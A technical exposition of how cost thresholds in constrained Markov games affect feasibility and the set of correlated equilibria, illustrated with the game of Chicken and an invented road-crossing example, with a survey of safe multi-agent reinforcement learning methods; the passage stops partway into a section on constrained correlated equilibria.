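# Safety thresholds in constrained Markov games: how they affect feasibility and the set of equilibria

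## Markov games, cost thresholds and correlated equilibrium

A Markov game models several players acting over a series of steps in a changing environment. At each step, the players choose actions simultaneously and each receives a reward. The environment then moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the players' actions. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in the early 1950s as stochastic games, and both names remain in use. A constrained Markov game also requires some cost, such as time spent in unsafe states, to stay on average at or below a threshold. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives the examples of countries that must jointly keep greenhouse emissions under a cap and vehicles that must avoid hitting one another. The same model underlies much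 work on safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment.

Someone usually has to choose the cost threshold before the game is solved. A very low threshold may leave the players with no feasible joint policy, and a very high one has no effect. The effect of thresholds in between is harder to predict, because a threshold restricts both the players' joint behavior and the ways each player can deviate from it for its own gain. A threshold can therefore create equilibria as well as eliminate them.

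### States, policies and expected cost

In Ni and colleagues' version, the game has $N$ players, a finite set of states and a finite number of steps $H$. Each player has a finite set of actions, and a joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$ lists one action per player. The first state comes from a known distribution $\rho$. If the players take joint action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$, player $i$ receives the reward $r^i_t(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$.

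A joint policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ of each joint action in each state at each step. Under a product policy each player randomises independently, so the probability splits into factors:

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \pi^1_t(a^1 \mid s) \times \dots \times \pi^N_t(a^N \mid s).$$

A correlated policy need not split into independent policies for each player. The players' choices can depend on shared signals, as drivers' choices depend on a traffic light. Every product policy is also a correlated policy in which the players ignore the signal.

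Now attach a cost $c_t(s,a)$ to each state and joint action. The expected cost of a policy is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t(s_t, a_t),$$

and the policy is feasible if $C(\pi) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. If there are several costs, each has its own threshold and a feasible policy meets them all. A threshold is binding at a policy whose cost equals it and slack at a policy whose cost is strictly lower. The player's expected total reward, $V^i(\pi)$, has the same form as $C(\pi)$ with $r^i_t$ in place of $c_t$.

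Papers differ in the direction of the constraint and in how they total costs. Ni and colleagues require a quantity to be at least its threshold, which is equivalent to putting an upper limit on its negative. In *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022) consider games that never end. They multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\alpha^{t-1}$ for some discount factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that later costs count for less, and require the discounted total to be at most a constant.

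Both kinds of limit apply to the expected cost over all possible runs of the game, so a single run can exceed them. If a crash costs 1 and everything else costs 0, a threshold of 0.1 permits a policy under which one run in ten ends in a crash.

### Occupancy measures

The expected cost is an awkward function of the policy, because what the players do early on changes how often they reach the later states. The standard remedy is to describe a policy by how often things happen under it. The occupancy measure $d_t(s,a)$ is the probability that at step $t$ the game is in state $s$ and the players take joint action $a$. It starts from $d_1(s,a) = \rho(s)\,\pi_1(a \mid s)$, and each later step follows from the one before:

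$$d_{t+1}(s',a') = \pi_{t+1}(a' \mid s') \sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\, P_t(s' \mid s,a).$$

In these terms the expected cost is a plain weighted sum,

$$C(\pi) = \sum_{t}\sum_{s,a} d_t(s,a)\, c_t(s,a),$$

which is linear in $d$. Doubling the frequency of a costly event doubles its contribution, whatever else the players do.

The feasible policies of a constrained Markov game may not form a convex set, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. In a two-step game, for example, the players can jointly stop in the first state at no cost, or continue to a second state, where a careful joint action costs 0 and a reckless one costs 1. One policy always continues and is then careful. Another always stops, but prescribes the reckless action in the second state, which it never reaches. Both have an expected cost of 0. Averaging the two policies state by state gives a policy that continues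 half the time and is then reckless half the time, so its expected cost is 1/4. With a threshold of 0.1, the two original policies are feasible but their average is not.

Averaging the two occupancy measures instead avoids this problem. Under the averaged measure, the players stop half the time and go on carefully the other half, at a cost of 0. The corresponding policy is $\pi_t(a \mid s) = d_t(s,a) / \sum_{a'} d_t(s,a')$ wherever the state has positive probability, and is arbitrary elsewhere. The reckless prescription does not affect this policy because it has zero weight in both occupancy measures.

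In general, a list of non-negative numbers $d_t(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some correlated policy exactly when the first-step total for each state matches $\rho$ and, at each later step, the total for each state equals the probability of moving into it from the step before. These conditions are linear, as is the requirement that the cost be at most $\tau$, so the feasible occupancy measures form a convex set with flat sides. Finding the lowest cost that any correlated policy can reach is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely.

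The set of product policies is not convex. Suppose that under one policy two players always choose the joint action (left, right), and under another they always choose (right, left). Both are product policies, since neither player randomises. A fifty-fifty mixture of them is not a product policy, because players who randomised independently would sometimes both go left. Ni and colleagues use convexity to prove that equilibria exist for correlated policies, and they identify the lack of convexity as the obstacle to a similar proof for product policies.

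### Correlated equilibrium in the game of Chicken

A policy can be feasible even if no self-interested player would follow it. The usual test of stability is equilibrium. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced correlated equilibrium, the form that suits correlated policies. A mediator draws a joint action at random from a distribution that all the players know, then privately tells each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain, on average, by disobeying when the others obey.

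Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, work with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to be Peaceful (P) or Aggressive (A). The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays P | Column plays A |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays P** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **Row plays A** | 10, 3 | 0, 0 |

This is a Markov game with one state and one step, so the occupancy measure is the probability $p$ of each of the four joint actions. Each player prefers to be aggressive against a peaceful opponent, and both do worst when both are aggressive.

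Suppose the mediator tells Row to play P. Row does not know what Column has heard, but can weigh the two cases. Obeying is worth $8p(P,P) + 3p(P,A)$, and switching to A is worth $10p(P,P) + 0$. Row obeys if the first is at least the second, that is, if $3p(P,A) \ge 2p(P,P)$. If the recommendation is A, obeying is worth $10p(A,P)$ and switching to P is worth $8p(A,P) + 3p(A,A)$. The same two comparisons for Column complete the set:

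$$3p(P,A) \ge 2p(P,P), \qquad 2p(A,P) \ge 3p(A,A),$$
$$3p(A,P) \ge 2p(P,P), \qquad 2p(P,A) \ge 3p(A,A).$$

(The $p(P,A)$ on the right of the second inequality in the printed paper is a misprint.) The left-hand pair keeps a player told P peaceful, which requires that player to think it likely enough that the opponent is about to be aggressive. The right-hand pair keeps an aggressive player from backing down, which requires the opponent to be likely enough to give way.

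Putting all the probability on $(P,A)$ or on $(A,P)$ gives a correlated equilibrium, but putting it all on $(P,P)$ or on $(A,A)$ does not. $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$ are also Nash equilibria, in which the players act independently and neither gains by changing strategy alone. In a third Nash equilibrium, both players randomise. If Column plays P with probability $q$, Row expects $8q + 3(1-q)$ from P and $10q$ from A, which are equal at $q = 3/5$. When both players play P with probability $3/5$, each expects 6, and all four inequalities hold with equality.

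A mediator can do better with a symmetric distribution, which puts the same weight $y$ on $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$. Both players get nothing at $(A,A)$, so the best such distribution gives it no weight, which leaves $p(P,P) = 1 - 2y$. Each player's expected payoff is then $8(1-2y) + 13y = 8 - 3y$, so $y$ should be as small as the inequalities allow. They require $3y \ge 2(1-2y)$, or $y \ge 2/7$. The best symmetric equilibrium therefore puts 3/7 on $(P,P)$ and 2/7 on each of the mixed cells, and each player's expected payoff is 50/7, about 7.14. No asymmetric correlated equilibrium has a larger total payoff, since averaging it with its mirror image would give a symmetric one with the same total.

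The four inequalities cut out a solid with five corners, and every correlated equilibrium of the game is a weighted average of them:

| Corner | (P,P) | (P,A) | (A,P) | (A,A) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row gives way | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3, 10 |
| Column gives way | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10, 3 |
| Independent randomising | 9/25 | 6/25 | 6/25 | 4/25 | 6, 6 |
| Best symmetric | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | 0 | 7.14, 7.14 |
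| Worst symmetric | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 4.88, 4.88 |

The last row shows that correlation can also make outcomes worse. Both players will still follow a mediator who recommends mutual aggression a quarter of the time and never recommends mutual peace.

In a game with many states, the mediator makes a new recommendation at every step. A deviation for player $i$ is a rule $\phi$ that replaces recommended actions with others, depending on the state. It is deterministic if each replacement is fixed and randomised if the player picks it at random. We write $\phi \circ \pi$ for the policy that results when player $i$ applies $\phi$ and everyone else follows the recommendations. The policy $\pi$ is a correlated equilibrium if $V^i(\pi) \ge V^i(\phi \circ \pi)$ for every player and every deviation. Ni and colleagues prove that, without constraints, it is enough to check deterministic deviations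 that depend only on the current step, state and recommendation. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use a weaker concept, in which each player must accept or reject the mediator's whole plan before hearing any recommendation.

### Two ways to combine a threshold with an equilibrium

One way to add a threshold is to leave the definition of equilibrium unchanged and keep only the correlated equilibria of the unconstrained game whose cost is at most $\tau$. These are the feasible correlated equilibria. The designer applies the threshold to the set of equilibria, and players can still make any deviation allowed in the unconstrained game.

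The other way writes the threshold into the players' options. A constrained correlated equilibrium is a feasible policy $\pi$ such that

$$V^i(\pi) \ge V^i(\phi \circ \pi) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } \phi \text{ with } C(\phi \circ \pi) \le \tau.$$

A profitable deviation now prevents the policy from being an equilibrium only if the deviation is also feasible. Applying the same requirement to product policies gives the constrained Nash equilibrium, which much of the literature calls a generalised Nash equilibrium.

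Chicken shows how much the two can differ. Let $(A,A)$ be a crash with a cost of 1 and let every other outcome have a cost of 0, so the expected cost is $p(A,A)$. Filtering the equilibria by this cost only removes some of them. A threshold of 0.2 excludes the worst symmetric equilibrium, which has a crash probability of 0.25. A threshold of 0.1 also excludes the equilibrium in which the players randomise independently, which has a crash probability of 0.16. At a threshold of 0, only the equilibria without crashes remain, and the best symmetric one among them still gives each player 7.14.

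The distribution with 3/5 on $(P,P)$ and 1/5 on each of $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$ pays each player 7.4, more than the best symmetric correlated equilibrium. It is not itself a correlated equilibrium. A player told P gains 0.6 by switching to A, because the opponent is usually peaceful. But the opponent is sometimes aggressive, so always switching raises the crash rate from 0 to 1/5. If the threshold is 0, that deviation is infeasible, and so is switching only occasionally, since any chance of switching brings some chance of a crash. The distribution is therefore a constrained correlated equilibrium. So is any mixture that puts positive weight on all three of $(P,P)$, $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$, and such mixtures can pay both players arbitrarily close to 8. Pure $(P,P)$ does not qualify, because a lone aggressor meets only peaceful opponents and never crashes, so the deviation is feasible.

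With a threshold of 0.1, the answer depends on which deviations are allowed. Always switching from P to A still breaks the limit, but switching with probability one half gives a crash rate of exactly 0.1, which is allowed, and gains 0.3. The 7.4 policy is therefore stable against deterministic deviations but not against randomised ones. Boufous and colleagues define the constrained equilibrium with deterministic deviations only. Ni and colleagues also allow randomised deviations, including ones that depend on the whole history of play, and point out that the deterministic version is strictly weaker, so comparing results from the two papers takes some care.

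Ni and colleagues also show that any randomised deviation can be treated, without loss of generality, as a single random choice among deterministic deviations, made at the start and kept throughout. Suppose the threshold is slack at $\pi$ and some player has a profitable deviation that would break it. The player can use that deviation with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and obey otherwise. Both the gain and the extra cost shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so for small enough $\varepsilon$ the randomised deviation stays within the threshold and is still profitable. Hence, if randomised deviations count, a policy that was not an equilibrium before can become one only where a threshold binds. If only deterministic deviations count, a policy can also become an equilibrium where the threshold is slack, as the 7.4 policy does at a threshold of 0.1.

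Tightening the threshold can remove feasible correlated equilibria but cannot add any, because the equilibria of the unconstrained game stay the same. For constrained correlated equilibria, Boufous and colleagues prove that a policy that is an equilibrium under a loose threshold remains one under any tighter threshold it still meets, because tightening gives no player new feasible deviations. Tightening therefore removes a constrained equilibrium only by making it infeasible, and it may add others. The same result, applied with the unconstrained game as the loose case, implies that every feasible correlated equilibrium is also a constrained correlated equilibrium.

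The choice between the two sets should depend on what stops a player from breaking the limit. Boufous and colleagues acknowledge that players might simply choose infeasible strategies. They write that the usual answers are agreements, self-restraint or outside enforcement such as regulation, and they set the question aside. It matters a good deal in practice, because in the 7.4 policy only the rule itself holds back a player told P. The rule is also hard to police because it concerns a probability. When a player told P plays A anyway, three times out of four the opponent is peaceful and no crash occurs. An enforcer would have to see the mediator's recommendations, or watch many rounds, to catch the violation. If nobody can do that, the feasible correlated equilibria are the safer set to rely on, because players have no incentive to deviate from them.

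### Common and playerwise constraints

The constraints so far have been common, meaning that every player faces the same costs and thresholds, so a policy that is feasible for one player is feasible for all. A cap on total emissions is an example. Playerwise constraints give each player $i$ its own cost $C^i$ and threshold $\tau^i$, as when each robot in a team has its own energy budget. A feasible policy must meet every player's thresholds, but a deviation by player $i$ must meet only player $i$'s own. Feng, Dorothy and Fu observe that research on safe multi-agent learning has mostly constrained each agent individually, and they study a shared constraint instead.

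Because each player's cost may depend on what the others do, one player's deviation can push another over its limit. If crashes in the earlier example count only towards Column's limit, the 7.4 policy is still feasible at a crash threshold of 0, since neither the threshold nor the behaviour that meets it has changed. But Row now has no limit and can gain 0.6 by switching from P to A. That switch puts Column over its limit even though Column has not changed its own behaviour, and the policy is no longer an equilibrium.

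Constraints that tie players together are older than constrained Markov games. Gérard Debreu considered them in 1952. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, let each player's constraints depend on every player's strategy and showed that an equilibrium exists when the payoffs are suitably concave. In 1994, Shimkin added limits on average cost to stochastic games in *Stochastic Games with Average Cost Constraints*, but mainly analysed zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, with constraints on one side only. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak credit Eitan Altman and Adam Shwartz with the first study of constrained stochastic games with finitely many states and actions, published in 2000. Altman and Shwartz let different players have different kinds of cost and looked for constrained Nash equilibria. Ni and colleagues trace the constrained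 correlated equilibrium to papers from 2022 to 2024.

Altman and Shwartz's existence result assumes a strong Slater condition. An ordinary Slater condition requires that the thresholds can be met with some slack. The strong form requires that each player can do this for its own thresholds whatever the others do. Ni and colleagues remark that this is demanding in traffic, because each vehicle must be able to guarantee by itself that nobody hits it.

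## A road crossing with an unsafe state: which thresholds can be met

This invented example adds states to one-shot Chicken and keeps its payoffs. Two drivers meet at a road crossing at every step, forever, and play Chicken. At each step the crossing is either safe or unsafe (for example, because of debris on the road). The crossing is unsafe at the next step with probability 0.5 if both drivers are aggressive, and 0.1 otherwise. The drivers' rewards do not depend on the state. The cost is the long-run share of time in the unsafe state, so a threshold of 0.25 allows the crossing to be unsafe at most a quarter of the time.

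### The ranges of a threshold

Suppose the drivers use the same joint distribution in both states, and let $z$ be the probability that both are aggressive. The chance that the next state is unsafe is then

$$0.5z + 0.1(1-z) = 0.1 + 0.4z.$$

This chance is the same at every step, so it is also the long-run share of unsafe time. It ranges from 0.10, when the drivers are never both aggressive, to 0.50, when they are always both aggressive. Policies that depend on the state or on past play cannot lower the share below 0.10 either, because the risk is at least 0.10 at every step.

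If both drivers ignore the state, neither driver's current action affects later payoffs. Repeating a joint distribution forever is therefore a correlated equilibrium of the unconstrained game exactly when that distribution is a correlated equilibrium of Chicken played once. Across these equilibria, $z$ lies between 0 and 1/4, so the share of unsafe time lies between 0.10 and 0.20. In the equilibrium where the drivers randomise independently, $z = 0.16$ and the share is 0.164.

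| Threshold | Largest $z$ allowed | Effect on these equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | No policy is feasible |
| 0.10 | 0 | Only those without mutual aggression remain |
| 0.15 | 0.125 | Independent randomising and the worst symmetric equilibrium drop out |
| 0.18 | 0.20 | The worst symmetric equilibrium drops out, independent randomising stays |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | All remain |
| 0.50 | 1 | All remain, and every policy is feasible |

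No drivers could meet a limit of 5%. A limit of 25% forbids many policies, including constant mutual aggression, but every equilibrium already meets it. Only limits from 10% up to 20% rule out some equilibria but not others.

Tightening the threshold within that range leaves the drivers little worse off. The best symmetric equilibrium involves no mutual aggression, so it remains at every feasible threshold, while the worst symmetric one is ruled out once the threshold falls below 0.20. But the two lopsided equilibria, in which one driver always gives way, also remain at every feasible threshold, because they keep unsafe time as low as the crossing allows.

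The 25% limit does not create new constrained correlated equilibria either, provided that randomised deviations are allowed. A new equilibrium would have to meet the limit exactly, with $z = 0.375$. Adding Chicken's two conditions for keeping an aggressive driver from backing down gives $p(A,P) + p(P,A) \ge 3z = 1.125$, which is impossible because probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. So at least one driver gains by backing down, and this deviation stays within the limit because it makes the crossing safer. The same argument applies to every threshold above 0.20.

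These results assume that drivers ignore the state. If they behaved differently when the crossing was unsafe, the state could act as a reward or a punishment for earlier play. The upper end of the window could then shift a little, but the floor of 0.10 would not change.

### Finding the lowest cost with a linear programme

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can compute the floor without thinking about equilibria. In this endless game, the occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ is a long-run share of steps. With two states and four joint actions, there are eight such numbers. The linear programme is to minimise $\sum_a d(\text{unsafe}, a)$, subject to the shares being non-negative, adding up to 1 and satisfying

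$$\sum_a d(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,P(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{for each state } s'.$$

This last condition requires the time spent in a state to equal the flow into it. For the unsafe state of the crossing it reads

$$\sum_a d(\text{unsafe},a) = 0.1 + 0.4\,[\,d(\text{safe},(A,A)) + d(\text{unsafe},(A,A))\,].$$

The right-hand side is smallest when both terms in the bracket are zero, so the minimum is 0.10.

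In more complex games, it is harder to tell by inspection which thresholds can be met. Suppose an unsafe crossing tends to stay unsafe, so after anything but mutual aggression it remains unsafe with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. The lowest share $u$ then solves $u = 0.1(1-u) + 0.3u$, which gives 0.125, so a threshold of 0.12 is no longer feasible.

The programme also grows quickly with the number of players. With two actions per driver, ten drivers have 1,024 joint actions in every state, and thirty have more than a billion.

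The top of the useful window depends on the equilibrium conditions, which are linear at the crossing because play has no effect on later rewards. In most Markov games, play does affect later rewards, so the conditions multiply the policy by the future value of each action. *Learning Density-Based Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that both are unknown, which makes the inequalities nonlinear. A designer may therefore know that a threshold is feasible without knowing whether it excludes any equilibria.

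### Why the ranges are hard to know in advance

Zhang and colleagues object to constrained methods because the designer has to choose a threshold before seeing any solution, and that choice affects both performance and feasibility. They propose using no threshold and instead picking, from all the correlated equilibria of the original game, one whose state frequencies come closest to a target. At the crossing, a target of zero unsafe time would select an equilibrium with $z = 0$, even though nobody can reach that target.

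Unknown transition probabilities make it harder to tell which thresholds are feasible. Suppose the designer must estimate the background risk of 0.1 by watching peaceful drivers. The standard error after $n$ steps is $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to 0.005 takes 3,600 steps. Until then, the designer can't tell whether a threshold of 0.095 is feasible.

Learning also takes more samples when the threshold is just above the floor. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) studies a single decision-maker who does not know the transitions and faces long-run average costs. It proves that a number of samples proportional to $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, is enough to meet the limit with no violation and come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward, where $\zeta$ is the slack that the limit leaves. If one planner controlled both drivers,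 moving the threshold from 0.12 to 0.11 would halve the slack and quadruple this bound on the number of samples.

A cautious designer who knew only that the background risk was between 0.08 and 0.12 would not set a threshold below 0.12. *Robust Constrained Markov Games* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies constrained games with several players and an uncertain model, and illustrates the theory with a grid-world experiment.

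The floor also depends on what all the players do. At the original crossing, either driver alone can secure a share of 0.10 by always giving way. Under a different rule, the next state is unsafe with probability 0.1 if both drivers are peaceful, 0.3 if exactly one is aggressive and 0.5 if both are. The drivers can still reach 0.10 if both are always peaceful. But a driver who faces a constantly aggressive opponent can do no better than 0.30, so the strong Slater condition fails for any threshold of 0.30 or less.

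The changed rule also means that the best symmetric equilibrium is now the safest of the unconstrained equilibria in which the drivers ignore the state. Its share is $0.1 \times 3/7 + 0.3 \times 4/7$, about 0.214, so none of these equilibria meets a threshold of 0.15, even though that threshold is feasible. Solving the linear programme would not reveal this, because the programme assumes that the drivers follow the prescribed policy.

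Even a correct range of achievable thresholds applies only to the average fraction of unsafe steps, so individual runs can exceed a threshold that the policy meets. If the drivers are never both aggressive, 100 steps contain 10 unsafe ones on average, which meets a threshold of 0.12 with room to spare. But about one run in five of that length contains more than 12 unsafe steps.

A longer run does not always bring the share of unsafe time closer to its expected value. Suppose the drivers see one shared signal before the first step and use it to choose how to behave for the whole run. With probability 7/8 they are never aggressive together, and with probability 1/8 they always are. The expected share of unsafe time is $7/8 \times 0.10 + 1/8 \times 0.50 = 0.15$, so the plan meets a threshold of 0.15. But one run in eight is unsafe half the time, however long it lasts.

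*The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games* (Das, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) gives a stronger guarantee for several agents with long-run average costs. The agents play in blocks of steps. After each block, they adjust a penalty on cost according to the violations so far, then move to a Nash equilibrium of the game with the new penalty. Within a single run, the resulting sequence of policies meets the thresholds with probability 1 in the long-run average, but the guarantee does not cover any fixed number of steps. The method also needs a solver that can find a Nash equilibrium each time the penalty changes.

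The multi-agent paper *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) uses action masking to enforce hard limits on a finite run. The system blocks any action that would use more energy than remains, so no run can exceed its energy budget. This works because each action's energy use is known beforehand and an action that uses no energy is always available. Masking cannot prevent the crossing from turning unsafe, because that happens one time in ten whatever the drivers do.

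### Relaxing the threshold or learning the floor

Researchers usually choose thresholds task by task, and the 2026 paper *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* shows why. It reports a test of a single cost limit of 20 on six simulated single-agent robot tasks. In two of them, returns fell to near zero for all four learning methods. In one of these, Button, the paper's own method kept its cost to 19.1, so the limit was feasible, but its return was only 1.78.

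One remedy is to let the learner relax the threshold and penalise it for doing so. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) does this for thresholds that may be infeasible. Let $V^*(\tau)$ be the best reward under threshold $\tau$, and let $h(x)$ be the penalty, set by the designer, for raising the threshold by $x$. The learner looks for the policy and relaxation that together maximise $V^*(\tau + x) - h(x)$. It stops relaxing the threshold when a small further increase would add no more to the reward than to the penalty. Over $T$ iterations, both the average shortfall in this objective and the average violation of the relaxed thresholds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

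Ding and colleagues first tested the method on a random problem with 20 states and 5 actions, where higher penalties for relaxing the limits led to less relaxation. They then had a robot monitor three areas under time requirements it could not meet. A method with fixed limits produced a policy that neglected one area, while the method that relaxed the limits covered all three.

If a single planner controlled both drivers at the crossing and began with a limit of 5%, this method should settle at 10%. The planner's best total reward is 16 per step, which it gets from constant peace, and loosening the limit beyond 10% does not increase that reward.

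The idea does not carry over easily to self-interested players. Ding and colleagues' analysis builds on their proof that loosening a limit never lowers the best reward. Constrained correlated equilibria lack this property. In Chicken played once, both drivers could earn more under a crash threshold of 0 than in the best symmetric equilibrium without a threshold. Self-interested players also maximise different rewards, so they may disagree about which limit to loosen.

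A second approach learns the floor from data. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) estimates this floor as the lowest discounted cost a single agent can reach from each state. A budget is feasible in a state if it is at least that cost, and the agent may take only actions whose lowest achievable cost is within the budget. The estimate does not depend on the reward, so one trained system can work with any budget.

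The crossing can illustrate the method if one controller steers both drivers and discounts later costs by a factor of 0.9 per step. The lowest expected cost is 0.9 from the safe state and 1.9 from the unsafe one. Mutual aggression in the safe state raises the cost from that state to 1.26. The controller can therefore meet a budget of 1 only from the safe state, and only by ruling out mutual aggression. It cannot meet a budget of 0.8 from either state.

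Now suppose the controller subtracts each cost from the budget as it occurs. After one safe step, the remaining budget, adjusted for discounting, is $1/0.9$, or about 1.11. If the next state is unsafe, the lowest expected cost is 1.9, so no action is allowed, although the controller has made no mistake. Brahmanage and Kumar recognise that exact accounting fails in random environments, so they track a different quantity there. On grid worlds, standard benchmarks and records of ship traffic, their method matched or beat earlier ones while remaining safe. With several independent drivers, though, one driver's lowest cost shifts whenever the others change their behaviour, so an estimate from old data could quickly become wrong.

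### One policy for many thresholds

Some methods make the threshold an input to the policy, so a designer can try several values without retraining. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an early example from 2023, trains one agent on a few thresholds and applies the policy to thresholds not used in training.

The cost that such a policy incurs may differ from the one requested. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) plotted the two against each other for policies trained on recorded data. Depending on the task, the policies exceeded the limit, stayed needlessly far below it, or did each at different settings. Wachi and colleagues therefore tune the requested cost by cautiously trying settings in the real environment and fitting a statistical model of the resulting cost.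 They prove that with high probability the search stays within the true limit. The theory behind the model covers only one agent and assumes nearly deterministic transitions, which rules out a crossing that turns unsafe at random one time in ten.

In other settings a limit exists but the agent does not know it, as when a self-driving car enters a country with different traffic laws. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study a single agent that estimates such limits from noisy observations while it learns. Over $T$ episodes, both the total reward lost and the total violation grow roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per episode of each shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that some policy meets the estimated limits with some margin, but a designer at the crossing would need to find out whether such a policy exists.

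### Adjusting limits for several agents

Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks*, adjust the thresholds of many agents during learning. Each agent is a device that can wait, process a task itself or send it to a shared server, which slows down when too many devices use it. Device $i$ has a limit $\theta_i$ on how often it may use the server. Raising one device's limit helps that device but harms the others by adding congestion. The devices first learn the best policies they can within their current limits. The system then estimates how a small change in each limit would affect total performance, uses these estimates to adjust all the limits, and lets the devices learn again.

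All limits began at 0, so no device could use the server at first. In small test environments, with results averaged over 15 runs, five rounds of adjusting the limits gave better rewards than independent learning at every system size. In the larger systems, independent learners did worse than devices that never used the server. A method that trained the devices jointly was competitive in small systems but fell behind as the number of devices grew. With ten devices, it needed six times the training budget to catch up. Starting from limits close to the final ones sped up the early rounds but left the final reward almost unchanged.

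Fox and colleagues can start with a threshold of zero, which is always feasible because any device can decline to use the server. Zero is not feasible at a crossing with a background risk. Their devices also share a common objective, and the limits are meant to coordinate them. A brief violation during training does no serious harm, and no device searches for profitable deviations.

Two other multi-agent papers vary how strongly they discourage cost, without learning a threshold. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose penalty on cost can be adjusted after training. A designer can run the model at a series of penalties, see how much reward it earns at each level of cost, and then choose a threshold. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, set limits by hand on team casualties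 in simulated StarCraft battles and train the agents mostly inside a learned simulator. With equal amounts of real experience, no method met a limit of zero casualties. The new method met 5 of the 12 looser limits, and the stronger of two older methods needed ten times the experience to match that. The older method's failures came partly from too little training, so a missed limit is not necessarily infeasible. The experiment doesn't show whether the zero-casualty limit was infeasible or the methods needed more training.

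## Chicken with a minimum total payoff: equilibria removed and equilibria added

At the first road crossing, tighter limits on unsafe time removed equilibria, but the best symmetric equilibrium met every limit that any policy could meet. This can change when a limit requires more than self-interested players would achieve on their own. Boufous and colleagues study such a limit in a single round of Chicken, where the expected total of the two players' payoffs must be at least $t$. The total is 16 if both players are peaceful, 13 if exactly one is aggressive and 0 if both are. This minimum becomes a limit on expected cost if the cost is defined as 16 minus the total payoff. The threshold is then $16 - t$, so a higher minimum means a tighter threshold.

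Feasible policies exist for every floor up to 16, where only mutual peace is left.

### Which of the original equilibria survive

The set of feasible correlated equilibria is easier to work out, because the floor only removes equilibria from it. Every correlated equilibrium of Chicken is a weighted average of five corner equilibria, and its total payoff is the same weighted average of their totals. The totals are 13 for each of the two lopsided equilibria, 12 for independent randomising, 9.75 for the worst symmetric equilibrium and 100/7 (about 14.29) for the best symmetric one. A floor of 9.75 or less therefore removes nothing, and a floor above 100/7 removes everything.

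To see what happens in between, take the symmetric equilibria first. Let $y$ now be the probability of $(P,P)$ and $z$, as before, the probability of $(A,A)$. The outcomes $(P,A)$ and $(A,P)$ then have probability $(1-y-z)/2$ each. A player told P stays peaceful if $3(1-y-z)/2 \ge 2y$, and a player told A stays aggressive if $1-y-z \ge 3z$. With the floor added, the conditions are

$$7y + 3z \le 3, \qquad y + 4z \le 1, \qquad 13 + 3y - 13z \ge t.$$

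In the $(y,z)$ plane, the first two conditions define a quadrilateral with corners $(0,0)$, $(3/7,0)$, $(9/25,4/25)$ and $(0,1/4)$. Its area is 111/1400, about 0.0793. The floor restricts this region to one side of a straight line, the side with fewer crashes and more mutual peace. At $t = 12$ the line passes through the corner for independent randomising, and an area of 0.0481 remains. At $t = 13$ it passes through $(0,0)$, which is a fair lottery between the two lopsided equilibria, and an area of 0.0193 remains. At $t = 14$ only a triangle remains, with corners $(1/3,0)$, $(3/7,0)$ and $(0.42,0.02)$ and an area of 0.00095.

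Including asymmetric equilibria makes the set three-dimensional. It consists of two pyramids on opposite sides of this four-sided base, each with an asymmetric equilibrium at its tip. Slices parallel to the base are smaller copies of it, so adding up the part of each slice that satisfies the payoff floor gives the share of the volume that remains.

| Floor $t$ | Symmetric equilibria left | All equilibria left | Least that either player can get |
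|---|---|---|---|
| 9.75 | 100% | 100% | 3 |
| 12 | 61% | 73% | 3 |
| 13 | 24% | 24% | 3 |
| 14 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 6.22 |
| 100/7 | one point | one point | 7.14 |
| above 100/7 | none | none | – |

These shares measure the size of a set, not how likely players are to end up in any part of it. The two columns already differ at floors of 12 and 14.

The last column shows that a floor above 13 also protects the worse-off player, although it constrains only the sum of the payoffs. A total above 13 requires some mutual peace, and a player told P stays peaceful only if the opponent is aggressive often enough. Since this applies to both players, each must sometimes be the aggressor, which rules out the lopsided equilibria and anything close to them. At the first crossing, those equilibria remained under every feasible limit.

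### Counting only feasible deviations

Boufous and colleagues focus mainly on the other definition, under which a profitable deviation matters only if it is feasible. They plotted the constrained correlated equilibria of Chicken for floors of 12, 14 and 15, allowing only deterministic deviations.

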